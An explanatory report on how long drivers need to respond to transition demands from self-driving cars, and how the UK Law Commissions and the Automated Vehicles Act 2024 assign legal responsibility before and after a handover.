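# Transition demands in automated vehicles: how long a driver needs to resume control and what the UK Law Commissions concluded

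## What a transition demand is and what a takeover involves

A transition demand is an instruction from a self-driving car to the person in the driving seat to take over the driving. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 68 mph in light traffic while that person reads a magazine. A roadworks sign comes up. The system cannot handle roadworks, so it beeps and shows a message on the dashboard. The person must stop reading, put the magazine down, find out what is happening outside and start driving, and they need to slow down first. Researchers recreated this scene in driving simulators, using real magazines, for the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025).

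Most of the law and research on transition demands is about how long a person needs to take control and who is responsible for the car in the meantime. Many of the terms used in Britain come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commissions, two public bodies that recommend reforms of the law. One covers England and Wales, and the other covers Scotland.

### The system and the person in the driving seat

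An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the road for a sustained period. Watching the road distinguishes it from driver assistance. Advanced cruise control can manage a car's speed, and other assistance features can steer, but neither responds to everything on the road, so the driver still has to.

Engineers usually describe the difference with the six levels, 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional body for automotive engineers. Three of the levels matter here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a stable stop if nobody responds, so a missed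 request is no longer critical to safety. The levels describe the role the designers intend for the person, regardless of what that person does. Somebody who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver and is neglecting that role.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 is not sharp. If nobody takes over, a Level 4 car may only stop in its own lane, and some Level 3 systems can do that too. The Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), a motorway feature governed by UN Regulation 157, counts as "conditional" automation, which is SAE's name for Level 3, yet it must stop the car by itself when nobody takes over. The Law Commissions therefore left the levels out of their recommendations and instead defined a self-driving feature as a driving mode that a regulator has judged safe and legal even if no person is monitoring the road or the vehicle. While such a feature is driving,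 the person in the driving seat is the user-in-charge, who is not the driver but must be fit and qualified to drive. Anything that person does in the meantime, such as reading, eating or using a phone, is a non-driving activity.

The scheme depends on a distinction between monitoring and being receptive to an alert. SAE illustrates receptivity with a ringing telephone or a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the road, while a user-in-charge only has to be receptive to the transition demand. The comparison with a telephone slightly understates the difficulty of a takeover, because a person taking over a moving car, unlike someone answering a call, needs to know quite a lot about the minute before the alert.

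SAE and the Law Commissions also disagree about what a user must be receptive to. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice an evident vehicle fault without an alert. If a tyre bursts, for example, the user should feel the car handling badly, switch on the hazard lights and pull over to the shoulder. The Law Commissions thought this was too much to expect of someone turning from another activity, since even attentive drivers often handle a blow-out badly. Under their scheme, the user-in-charge has a duty to take over the driving only in response to a transition demand.

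### What sets off a demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the international technical rules for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), originally for speeds up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. The timing it requires for a transition demand depends on the cause of the demand.

A planned event is one that the system has on record in advance, such as the exit where the journey leaves the motorway. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. An unplanned event is likely to happen at some point, but the system has no advance record of it. Examples are bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling off a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

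The UN list of unplanned events includes roadworks. The Department for Transport's researchers described their roadworks demands as planned, although their own definitions also class road construction as unplanned. Their participants did not know when the roadworks would come. The sign appeared after two to four minutes, and the demand came with it. Comparing "planned" takeovers across studies therefore requires checking how much warning participants had.

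The system must also issue a transition demand immediately if a fault stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements. If the fault is severe, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. This is the UN term for what the car does when nobody takes over. The British term is risk mitigation manoeuvre, and the Law Commissions expected it to be at least a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing. The UN's examples of a severe vehicle failure include a sudden loss of tyre pressure, so an ALKS car may act first when a tyre bursts, whereas SAE would leave the response to an alert human.

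The system must also issue a demand when the person seems unable to respond. Leaving the seat for more than a second or undoing the seat belt triggers one. To catch less obvious absences, the United Nations rules require at least two kinds of evidence from the last 30 seconds that the person is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or some input to the controls. Without that evidence the system gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. If somebody passed out, the warning could therefore come 30 seconds later, the demand 15 seconds after that, and the car would begin to stop at least 10 seconds after the demand. The rules permit this 55-second delay, but a good eye-closure sensor should shorten it, since the system may judge the person unavailable at any time.

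### From the alert to steady driving

Many studies call the transition demand a takeover request, and call what follows the takeover. The person perceives the alert (a sound, a light, a vibrating seat), works out what it means and chooses a response. They move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, then begin to steer, brake or accelerate. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a literature review for the Department for Transport, takes this sequence from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

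The stages overlap. Drivers look up at the road while their hands and feet are moving to the controls, and they begin to perceive and understand the situation as they move. In typical experiments, they first glance at the road within a second, and their hands and feet reach the controls within about two. Kinnear and colleagues connect this overlap with threaded cognition theory, a psychological account of how people carry out separate tasks at the same time.

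A person can easily have their hands on the wheel before they have seen enough to choose a sensible response. An ALKS car has a partial safeguard against this. If the person takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand but does not steer, brake or accelerate, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches itself off.

Physically preparing to drive can involve more than returning the hands and feet to the controls. In one simulator study that Kinnear and colleagues describe, some people had moved their seats to relax or to make room for a laptop, and some had swapped their driving glasses for reading glasses. The UN rules require the car's own displays to suspend films and other such activities as soon as a demand begins, but this does not interrupt a driver who is reading a paper magazine.

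The takeover continues after the driver first touches the pedals. Steering and speed tend to be unsteady for the first three to five seconds of manual driving, and some drivers drift across the lane markings. Researchers use the term takeover quality for how well a person drives just after resuming control, which can be poor even when the takeover is fast. They measure it by lane keeping, speed control, hazard response or collisions.

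What the magazine reader lacks at the moment of the beep is situational awareness. The usual definition, which Mica Endsley published in 1988, has three levels:

- **Perception** is noticing what is there. The person sees the roadworks sign, the cones and a van in the next lane.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what those things mean together. The van's lane is about to close, a lower speed limit applies, and that is why the demand came.
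- **Projection** is anticipating what happens next. The van will have to move across within a few seconds, so the person eases off to leave it a gap.

People can get the gist of a scene within about a second. The Department for Transport's researchers point out that this is enough time to grab the wheel and brake, but that knowing whether braking is the right thing to do may take longer. That understanding is also much harder to measure. Studies often rely on eye movements, such as the time until the driver first glances at a side mirror, but a glance is weak evidence that the driver perceived what was there and hardly any evidence that they could predict what would happen next.

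### Four lengths of time

Much confusion in this subject comes from four quantities that all start with the demand and all come out in seconds.

| Quantity | When it ends | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | The person resumes control, by whatever sign the study uses | The person's behaviour |
| Time budget | The time allowed for the takeover runs out | The system's design or the experimenter |
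| Transition period | The user-in-charge counts as the driver even without having taken over | The legal scheme |
| Time to regain situational awareness | The person perceives, understands and can anticipate the traffic | The person and the road |

In an invented version of the roadworks case, the system allows 10 seconds for the takeover. The person starts steering after 4 seconds but does not properly grasp the surrounding traffic until 12. The takeover looks successful because the takeover time of 4 seconds is well within the time budget of 10, but the person drives for 8 seconds without full awareness. They are legally responsible for all 8, because under the Law Commissions' scheme responsibility passes when the person takes control, or at the end of the transition period if they have not.

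Some studies measure takeover time to the driver's first glance at the road, some to the first touch of the controls, and others to full manual driving. The Department for Transport's project used two methods in one experiment. At University College London, a participant regained control by using the wheel or pedals, while at Loughborough University, the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher switched the car to manual.

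The same report gives a range of roughly 3 to 20 seconds for taking over with sufficient awareness. The 3 seconds is an average time to take back control on a real road. The 20 seconds comes from an experiment in which people watched traffic videos and then reconstructed the positions of the cars, without taking over a vehicle. Because the two figures measure different things, a regulator could not sensibly average them.

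The transition period and the time budget can easily be the same length, but only the transition period determines who the driver is. The United Nations rules call the duration of the demand itself the "transition phase". In the British scheme, the authorised self-driving entity has to show that the demand gives people enough time. This entity is the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and answers for how it drives itself.

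### How far the car travels

An ALKS car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond to a transition demand before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h, 313 metres at 70 mph (the usual motorway limit in Britain) and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

The system keeps control of the car until the person takes over. It may slow the car down, but these figures assume a constant speed. The distance matters because the car is getting closer to the roadworks in the meantime.

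For a planned event, the car also needs room to stop. Under the United Nations rules, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. At constant deceleration, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives about 35 metres from 60 km/h, 122 metres from 70 mph and 163 metres from 130 km/h. Including the ten seconds of travel before braking, the demand has to begin roughly 200, 435 and 525 metres before the event at those speeds, and earlier if the braking is gentler.

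An unplanned event has no such margin, because the system can issue the demand only after it detects the problem. If it detects the cones from 250 metres away at 70 mph, the car will reach them in eight seconds unless it slows down. The person with the magazine gets the full ten seconds only if the system brakes during the transition.

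## What the Law Commissions recommended

In 2018 the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on automated vehicles. They had never before been asked to design reforms for a technology that was still being developed. They consulted in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020, and by their own count received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings. Most of their thinking on transition demands dates from the last round, when they published Consultation Paper 3. Of the 117 responses to that paper, a fifth came from manufacturers, developers and fleet operators, and 16% from lawyers.

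The final report was published on 26 January 2022 with 75 recommendations, most of them for a new Automated Vehicles Act. It had no legal force. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments would decide whether to legislate, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's press release, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). Chapter 3 of the report sets out the requirements a transition demand must meet before a regulator may treat a feature as self-driving, and Chapter 8 sets out who is responsible for the driving before and after the demand.

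### The test in Recommendation 2

Recommendation 2 would write the Law Commissions' definition of self-driving into law, so that the regulator could authorise a feature only if it drives safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The Commissions accepted that a very good driver assistance feature can look much like a self-driving one, but they still wanted a sharp legal line between the two. Their reasons were that people find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it, and that someone who has permission to look away cannot fairly be held responsible for what they failed to notice.

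A feature that relies on transition demands can pass the test on three conditions:

- The demand gives clear signals to more than one sense.
- The user-in-charge has sufficient time to gain situational awareness before the transition period ends.
- There is sufficient protection against injury or damage if the user-in-charge does not take over.

Regulators would have to work out what "sufficient" means in the last two. A feature fails the test outright if it needs the person to respond to something on the road without a transition demand.

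### No duty to respond without a demand

On that last rule, the Commissions disagreed with SAE and with lawmakers in several countries. SAE's example of a burst tyre surprised them. In Consultation Paper 3 they noted that over 700 people died in the United States in 2017 in incidents involving tyre blow-outs, when almost every car had a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. Drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which is about the worst response, and the Commissions thought the automated driving system more likely to hold the car steady. The point about panic braking is more persuasive than the death toll, which is weak evidence by itself because it leaves out the drivers who coped.

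German law allows the driver to look away but requires them to remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over when prompted and when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Examples raised in the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, were important road signs and bad weather. The Law Commissions doubted that a person who was not concentrating would notice a road sign, or notice that the car was disobeying it.

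The French rules and the Australian proposal concentrate on emergency vehicles. In France the person at the wheel must be ready to take control immediately to let an emergency vehicle pass, stop for an official or follow a traffic officer's instructions. Australia's National Transport Commission proposed in 2021 that users stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures, and regain control "without undue delay". This is less strict than "immediately", but the Law Commissions thought it would be hard to say what delay was undue, which matters to somebody facing a serious criminal charge.

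Sirens are probably the best case for expecting people to respond unprompted, because a loud noise can reach someone who is not looking at the road. In Consultation Paper 3, the Law Commissions conceded that this was "a little more credible" than expecting people to spot a road sign. But a duty to hear sirens would exclude many deaf users and require some limit on loud music. The Law Commissions also suspected that lists of events users should respond to unprompted were based on the limits of automated driving systems (ADS), with little research into what people could do. Such lists might then "blame human users for failures within the ADS".

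The Law Commissions' solution came partly from WMG, a research and teaching department at the University of Warwick. A manufacturer may decide that its system will not deal with emergency vehicles, but the system must then be able to detect them so that it can issue a transition demand, which gives the person a proper signal and time to respond. The same would apply to floods and other fairly common hazards. The system would not need to cope with very rare events, such as a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway.

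This leaves a gap when the system fails to detect that it cannot handle a situation, because nobody in the car has a legal duty to step in. A user-in-charge who notices the danger may take over at any time but does not have to. Taking over requires a confirmation step, which guards against doing so by mistake.

The Law Commissions considered closing this gap with a criminal offence but dropped the idea. In their first consultation, they asked whether a user-in-charge who knew of a risk of serious injury should have to take reasonable steps to avert it. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, replied that people would then intervene with a poor understanding of the road and interrupt systems that were operating safely. The law firm Burges Salmon objected that people could protect themselves from prosecution by being as inattentive as possible.

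The rule covers only driving. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders asked about a small fire inside the car that does not yet affect the system. The Law Commissions answered that the user-in-charge should deal with it, as any passenger should, because responding to a fire is not part of driving.

### Signals that a deaf user can feel

If the transition demand is the only thing a person must respond to, they have to be able to perceive it. Hearing loss affects about 11 million people in the UK, or one in six, and a profoundly deaf person can hold a car driving licence. The United Nations rules for ALKS, as the Law Commissions described them in 2020, required a visual signal plus either a sound or a haptic signal (one a person can feel). A manufacturer could therefore comply with a light and a beep, but a deaf person reading a magazine would miss the beep and would probably not be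 looking at the light.

The Law Commissions wanted transition demands to include visual, audible and haptic signals. The haptic signal might be a shaking seat or a tug on the seat belt. The Law Commissions thought it would be perverse if people who can drive an ordinary car could not be the user-in-charge of an automated one, and respondents to their consultation agreed unanimously that people with hearing impairments should be able to take that role. According to the Law Commissions' summary, some respondents also raised the needs of drivers who have arthritis, use adapted steering wheels or sit in their own wheelchairs. A vibrating car seat may be little use to someone in a wheelchair, and a person with arthritis may feel the alert but need longer to grip the wheel.

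The person must also be able to tell a demand from a suggestion. Some manufacturers were discussing softer prompts for situations in which the system could continue, but only at a reduced speed, for example because the weather had changed. Consultation Paper 3 calls these prompts "transition information". Ignoring one would have no legal consequences, whereas ignoring a transition demand could lead to a criminal conviction. The Commissions wanted the regulator to approve the distinction and users to learn it in training.

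### Why the Commissions did not fix a transition period

In Consultation Paper 3, the Law Commissions would say only that the transition period should be "at least 10 seconds". This matched the minimum wait in the ALKS rules. Several studies suggested that ten seconds was enough, but the findings were inconsistent.

The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety research centre funded by insurers, thought ten seconds was too short. They cited three studies to show that people typically take over within a few seconds but need 15 to 40 seconds to understand the traffic well enough to make a correct evasive decision. The longer figure is closer to the Commissions' test, which was whether drivers had time to gain situational awareness. But the Commissions also pointed out that people given more time may wait until the last moment to put down what they are doing, so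 a 40-second period would not necessarily mean 40 seconds of attention to the road.

Many of those who responded doubted that ten seconds would be enough. The final report deals with the question in paragraphs 3.26 to 3.35, where the Law Commissions set out several incompatible views:

- Some respondents doubted that taking over a moving car could ever be safe without far more than ten seconds' notice. They argued that disengagement may cause fatigue, and that people's driving skills will fade as they drive less.
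- Others wanted the period to vary with urgency, and to be shorter if, for example, a vulnerable road user was at risk.
- Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested working out the period from what people would typically be allowed to do in the car, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

Neither of the first two ideas solves the problem. Extra seconds may help someone who is tired or absorbed in a book, but they cannot restore a skill that has faded over several years. A shorter period in an emergency would make the person responsible sooner, when they most need time to understand the road. It might still be better if a prompt human response could prevent a collision, but that depends on people being able to respond well at short notice, which the other respondents doubted.

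Foreign laws and international proposals did not provide a figure either. German law requires a "sufficient time buffer", and a draft United Nations resolution on non-driving activities called for "sufficient lead time". French law came closest by requiring each system's conditions of use to specify a maximum transition period, but it did not set the length.

The Law Commissions declined to specify a period, citing the many uncertainties and "the absence of reliable evidence". They had a literature review by Kinnear and colleagues that found no single accepted takeover time, and they thought different driving conditions might call for different periods. The final report mentions a ten-second minimum they had suggested for ALKS, but Recommendation 2 contains no number, so the recommendation itself would set no minimum for a feature designed for slower roads or for something other than lane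 keeping.

Instead, the authorised self-driving entity would have to justify its chosen period in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The regulator would evaluate that justification and issue guidance as more information became available. The company knows its system best, but it also has an interest in a shorter period, which moves responsibility to the user-in-charge sooner and reduces how long the system must keep driving. Much therefore depends on how rigorously the regulator tests the safety case, and in 2022 the regulator would have had the same limited evidence as the Commissions.

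The Law Commissions agreed with Reimer that people take longer to emerge from more immersive activities. They wanted the Highway Code to give standard guidance on permitted activities for each type of feature, because a different list from every manufacturer would confuse the public. They also wanted initial bans on sleeping and using handheld phones. Under the standard guidance, a company would have to allow for the most absorbing permitted activity when justifying the transition period in its safety case, and could not assume that its customers would only look out of the window.

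### When nobody takes over

Some people will miss the demand however long the period is. The Law Commissions described two lines of defence in paragraph 3.42. The first is that the user-in-charge becomes legally responsible for the driving when the transition period ends, which gives them a strong reason to respond. The second is that the car carries out a risk mitigation manoeuvre, even if that is only a stop in lane.

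A substantial minority of respondents thought that a car which could only stop in its lane should not count as self-driving. The insurers and Thatcham Research had already argued that ALKS failed their requirements for this reason. They said the car should reach a hard shoulder or a safe refuge, and others wanted it to drive to a motorway service station.

The Law Commissions would not require automated cars to leave the live lanes in every case. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder because traffic uses every lane, and government advice to drivers who could not reach a refuge there was to move into the left-hand lane and switch on the hazard lights. A universal requirement would demand more of an automated car than of a human driver, and might delay the technology and its benefits. The comparison with human drivers is fair for a breakdown, but less so for a missed transition demand,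 because the car may be working perfectly and have stopped only because nobody took over.

Regulators could still require more than a stop in lane. The Commissions expected the safety case to include data on how likely users were to miss a demand and how the vehicle would respond if they did. They also thought the road itself might help, for example if the motorway operator could close the lane immediately.

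### Responsibility during a ten-second period

Chapter 8 divides a driver's legal duties into those that arise from dynamic driving and those that do not. Dynamic driving means watching the road and responding with the controls from moment to moment, and its offences include speeding, careless driving and dangerous driving. Under Recommendation 44, the user-in-charge would be immune from offences and civil penalties that arise from dynamic driving while a self-driving feature is engaged. They would remain responsible for other duties, including insurance, the load and children's seat belts.

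If the car drives badly in the meantime, the regulator raises this with the authorised self-driving entity and can impose sanctions. Anybody the car injures can claim from its insurer without proving fault, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

A person who tampers with the system loses the immunity. The Law Commissions gave the examples of putting a weight on the driving seat and warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer so that the system would run in freezing weather. French law is stricter and grants immunity only to people who followed the system's terms of use. The Commissions rejected this approach because manufacturers could write ever longer terms and leave users to judge, for instance, whether rain was moderate or heavy. They thought the system should be designed not to switch on in unsuitable conditions.

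The immunity ends when the person takes control. If they have not done so by the end of the transition period, Recommendation 48 gives them the legal responsibilities of a driver anyway.

Suppose the transition period is 10 seconds and the car is travelling at 70 mph on an English motorway when the demand begins. The driver might take over after 6 seconds. If the driver never responds, the car starts braking at 10 seconds and, at a steady 4 metres per second squared, stops in a live lane about 8 seconds later.

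| Time since the demand | Person who takes over at 6 seconds | Person who never responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 seconds | User-in-charge, immune from dynamic offences | User-in-charge, immune from dynamic offences |
| 6 to 10 seconds | Driver, liable for offences such as speeding or careless driving, but with a special defence just after the handover | User-in-charge, still immune |
| 10 to 18 seconds | Driver | Legally the driver while the car brakes itself; possibly careless or dangerous driving |
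| After 18 seconds | Driver | Legally the driver of a car standing in a live lane; liable for stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly for careless or dangerous driving |

A person who takes over four seconds early gives up their immunity for those four seconds. If they drift into another lane 8 seconds into the transition period, they are responsible as the driver, even though the period has not ended. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible if the system drifts at that point because nobody has taken over.

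If the person never responds, the Law Commissions would make them criminally liable for anything the vehicle does after 10 seconds, even though the system is still steering and braking. Missing the demand is not an offence in itself, so the person would have committed no offence if the car parked itself safely and legally at the roadside. If the car caused a fatal collision, the charge could be as serious as causing death by dangerous driving, an example the Law Commissions gave in Consultation Paper 3.

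The system also legally counts as engaged when it has stopped working. If it failed completely 3 seconds into the transition period and the car stopped suddenly and dangerously in its lane, the Law Commissions would not hold the user-in-charge responsible for the stop, because the user had not taken control and the period had not ended.

### The defence after a handover

A person who takes over may inherit a problem the system created. In Consultation Paper 3, the Commissions gave the example of an automated car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. A user-in-charge who takes over to correct the mistake immediately becomes a driver going the wrong way, which is an offence even if nobody is hurt. The Commissions proposed a defence where, given what the system had done, a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence".

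Of the 71 respondents who answered this question, 54 agreed, but several thought the wording too strict. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, pointed out that even a competent and careful driver does not drive equally well all the time. Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, described somebody who looks up from another activity, sees that a crash is imminent and grabs the controls. They may do their best and still respond less well than a driver who was already paying attention, and prosecuting them would be unlikely to deter anybody or make the roads safer.

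The phrase "could not have avoided" could lead a court to look for anything a good driver might conceivably have done, and with hindsight there is often something. The Law Commissions therefore widened the defence in Recommendation 47 to protect a person who drove as well as a court could reasonably expect of a competent and careful driver in the same situation. That situation can include having just looked up from a magazine.

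The defence matters most for offences that do not depend on the quality of the driving. Suppose the system is slow to react to a temporary 50 mph limit, and the person takes over at 6 seconds with the car doing 65 mph. They are immediately speeding, but they have a good defence if they brake smoothly, since braking hard in traffic would be worse driving. They lose that defence if they are still doing 65 mph a minute later.

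The defence ends somewhere between those two. It covers the period "immediately following" a handover, but the Commissions did not say how long that is. This could be a problem for a driver who has taken the controls but does not yet understand the traffic around them.

A person who intervenes without a demand and makes things worse is in a weaker legal position. For example, they might seize the wheel and cause a crash when the system might have been about to swerve around an obstacle. Some respondents to the first consultation wanted leniency because interventions are difficult, while others thought it artificial to blame a system that was no longer in control. The Law Commissions chose to treat the person as a driver from the moment they take control, with the defence available if they meet its terms. This mildly discourages intervention, which fits the principle that users-in-charge need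 respond only to demands.

### Medical emergencies

A user-in-charge who has had a stroke will not respond to any demand, however clear. The insurer AXA UK wanted an explicit exemption for proven health emergencies. The Law Commissions thought the existing law usually produced the right result, since a person generally has a defence if an emergency they could not foresee left them unable to drive. But the rules behind that result are complicated and uncertain, and those in Scotland differ from those in England and Wales.

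Courts in England and Wales treat a loss of control differently depending on whether its cause was external, such as a blow to the head, or a malfunction of the body. An external cause can support a defence of automatism, meaning involuntary conduct, and lead to an acquittal, while an internal cause can force the defendant to plead insanity. Two cases involving diabetic defendants show how arbitrary this distinction is. One defendant had taken insulin and then failed to eat, and could plead automatism because the insulin came from outside the body. The other had failed to take his insulin, and had to rely on insanity because the diabetes itself had caused the episode. A successful insanity plea leads to a special verdict, after which the court can order supervision or detention in hospital.

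A stroke or heart attack seems to fall on the insanity side of that line. The Law Commission of England and Wales nevertheless declined to recommend a special rule for automated vehicles, because drivers who fall ill in ordinary cars face the same problem. It had criticised the law in a 2013 discussion paper and planned to return to the subject, hoping for reform across all driving offences.

The Scottish Law Commission had no such project under way. In Scotland, binding case law limits automatism to external causes that the person had no reason to foresee. This excludes heart attacks, epilepsy and diabetes, although prosecutors do not always seem to apply the distinction. The Commissions therefore recommended a defence for Scotland alone (Recommendation 49). It would apply if the transition demand had expired and the person had to resume driving, but a sudden medical condition seriously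 impaired their ability to do so. The person must not have caused the condition or been reasonably able to anticipate it.

Under these recommendations, someone who had a stroke would have a defence designed for such cases in Scotland, but would still face the existing legal uncertainties in England. The vehicle would need to stop equally well in both countries, because the drivers behind would face the same stationary car.

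### Whether the scheme blames people for being slow

Recommendation 48 looks harsh given the Commissions' own view of the evidence. They thought nobody could yet say reliably how long people need to regain situational awareness, and that the time varies with the person, the road and the activity. Yet criminal responsibility passes at a fixed moment, so a careful but slow person who was doing something the rules allowed could be liable for a stop that the regulator had approved in advance.

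The Law Commissions replied that safety requires people to respond, so the law should attach consequences to a failure to take over. They tried to make those consequences proportionate by tying them to what the car does next. In Japan, a driver who ignored a demand could be fined up to ¥100,000 (about £715 at the time), while a model law from the US Uniform Law Commission had no penalty for the driver. In Consultation Paper 3, the Commissions argued that £715 would be far too little if a car caused a multiple collision by stopping on a fast-moving motorway. They hoped that failing to take over would become less serious as cars got better at stopping safely.

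This addresses the concern about punishing harmless lapses too harshly, but it makes a person's guilt depend on engineering they did not choose. If two people miss the same demand for the same reason, the one whose car stops in a lay-by has committed no offence, while the one whose car stops in the middle lane may face a charge of dangerous driving.

Recommendation 2 offers better protection because the period must be long enough and the company has to prove it. How much it helps a slow person depends on which people the regulator considers when judging whether the period is sufficient. If a safety case showed that 99 people in 100 regain awareness within the period, a regulator might reasonably be satisfied, but the hundredth would still become legally responsible when the period ended, before regaining awareness.

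It is also unclear how far Recommendation 47 would help that person. It covers offences just after a handover, and the Commissions described a handover as complete when the person takes over, voluntarily or on demand. A footnote in Chapter 3 applies the same defence to the loss of immunity at the end of the period, where the system caused the problem. But a system that brakes to a halt as designed, because nobody responded, has arguably not caused the problem. Someone who takes the wheel at 9 seconds with little idea of what is around them can clearly invoke the defence. The claim is weaker for someone who spends those 9 seconds checking the mirrors and is still not ready at 10, although they may have behaved more sensibly.

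## The rules that followed: the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the UN ten-second minimum

In August 2022 the UK government committed itself to a legal framework based on the Law Commissions' recommendations. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the Act as implementing the Commissions' review, which is broadly right for transition demands. But Parliament changed some of the wording, and a few of the changes could determine whether a slow or absent-minded person has committed an offence.

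In Britain, a car with a self-driving feature will need type approval and then authorisation under the Act. Type approval covers technical requirements, many of which come from United Nations regulations. Authorisation determines whether the feature counts as self-driving. Only authorisation changes who is legally responsible, so someone using a type-approved automated lane keeping system (ALKS) that hasn't been authorised is still an ordinary driver and must watch the road.

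### What the Act requires of a transition demand

Section 7 of the Act, headed *Transition demands* (2024), defines a transition demand as a demand from the vehicle's equipment that the user-in-charge assume control by the end of a transition period, which begins when the vehicle communicates the demand. The section does not specify how many seconds the period lasts. Under it, the Secretary of State for Transport must impose requirements on five subjects, three of which correspond to the conditions in the Commissions' Recommendation 2.

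| Subject | Recommendation 2 | Section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Clear signals to more than one sense | Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled users |
| Length of the period | Sufficient time to gain situational awareness | Long enough to prepare to assume control, and to assume it |
| Driving during the period | No separate condition | The vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally |
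| End of the period | No separate condition | The vehicle gives a further alert |
| Failure to take over | Sufficient protection against injury or damage | The vehicle deals safely with the situation |

The new wording on the length of the transition period may be the most important change, because it does not mention situational awareness. On a narrow reading, "prepare to assume" control means putting down a magazine and finding the pedals. Ten seconds would then be enough for a person who can start steering after 4 seconds but does not understand the traffic until 12, although it would fail the Commissions' test. The Department for Transport does not seem to favour the narrow reading. Its call for evidence on the detailed rules, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes the transition period as time to regain situational awareness, but a court would start from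 the words of the Act.

The requirement on signals is stronger than the Commissions' in one respect, since two kinds of signal would not satisfy it if some users could perceive neither. But the reference to disabled users applies only to perceiving the demand, so someone with arthritis who needs longer to grip the wheel has to rely on the general requirement that the period be long enough.

The further alert is a sensible addition, but it would be more useful two or three seconds earlier. The Department for Transport says it will warn people when their immunity is about to end, yet section 7 places it "at the end of the transition period", by which time the immunity has gone.

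All five requirements apply only so far as the Secretary of State considers them reasonably practicable. Regulations will contain the general requirements, and the Secretary of State can attach extra conditions to an individual authorisation. The Secretary of State could, for example, require at least ten seconds for every feature and a longer period for one that lets people watch films on a fast road. Section 7 would also allow the Commissions' plan for each company to justify its own period.

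### When the user-in-charge loses immunity

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), follows the Commissions on the main point, which is that a user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives and has no duty to step in without a demand. A person who takes control stops being the user-in-charge. If they do not take control, the immunity ends with the transition period, provided the car issued the demand as its authorisation requirements specified. If those requirements included a vibrating seat and the seat did not vibrate, the deadline would have no legal effect.

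Section 48 also preserves the immunity of a person who misses a valid demand if an offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed demand, in breach of its requirements. For example, if the car should stop on the hard shoulder but swerves into a van on the way, the user-in-charge would not be guilty of careless driving, even though they ignored the demand. The Commissions had covered problems caused by the system after a missed demand only in a footnote.

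This does not help a person who misses a transition demand if the requirements allow the car to stop in lane and it does so properly. The car has then breached nothing, and the person can still face a charge. The Act therefore keeps the part of the Commissions' scheme that looked harshest.

The Act reaches that result by a different legal route. In the Commissions' scheme, the user-in-charge is not the driver but acquires a driver's responsibilities when the transition period ends. Under section 49, the user-in-charge counts as the driver from the start and is protected by the immunity. However, the section does not let the law treat the car's behaviour as the person's doing when they did not in fact bring it about. If the user-in-charge missed the deadline, a court would presumably ask how it would judge a driver who sat reading while the car slowed to a halt in traffic, which looks like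 careless driving at least. An offence that consists only of stopping in the wrong place would be harder to attribute to the user-in-charge. The Department for Transport takes the broader view that the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the vehicle's driving behaviour after the transition period. No court can settle the question until a car has been authorised.

For the moments after a handover, section 47 replaces the defence in Recommendation 47 with an extension of the immunity. It applies on two conditions:

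- The offence results from something the vehicle did while the person was its user-in-charge.
- The offence does not also result from the person's later driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

The Commissions had limited their defence to the period "immediately following" a handover without saying how long that was. The Act does not need a time limit because it protects a driver who takes over a speeding car until their own failure to slow down also becomes a cause of the offence.

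In another respect, section 47 may be narrower than the Commissions intended. A car could hand over at a lawful speed in the middle of its lane, and the new driver could then move into a van they had not noticed, perhaps because they had looked up only five seconds earlier. The car did nothing to cause the collision, although a lawyer might argue that the demand itself was "something done by the vehicle". Without that argument, the driver would have to show that they met the ordinary standard of careful driving. The Department for Transport makes the provision sound even stricter by saying that it applies where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided" the offence. The Commissions abandoned that wording after consultation, and it is not in the Act.

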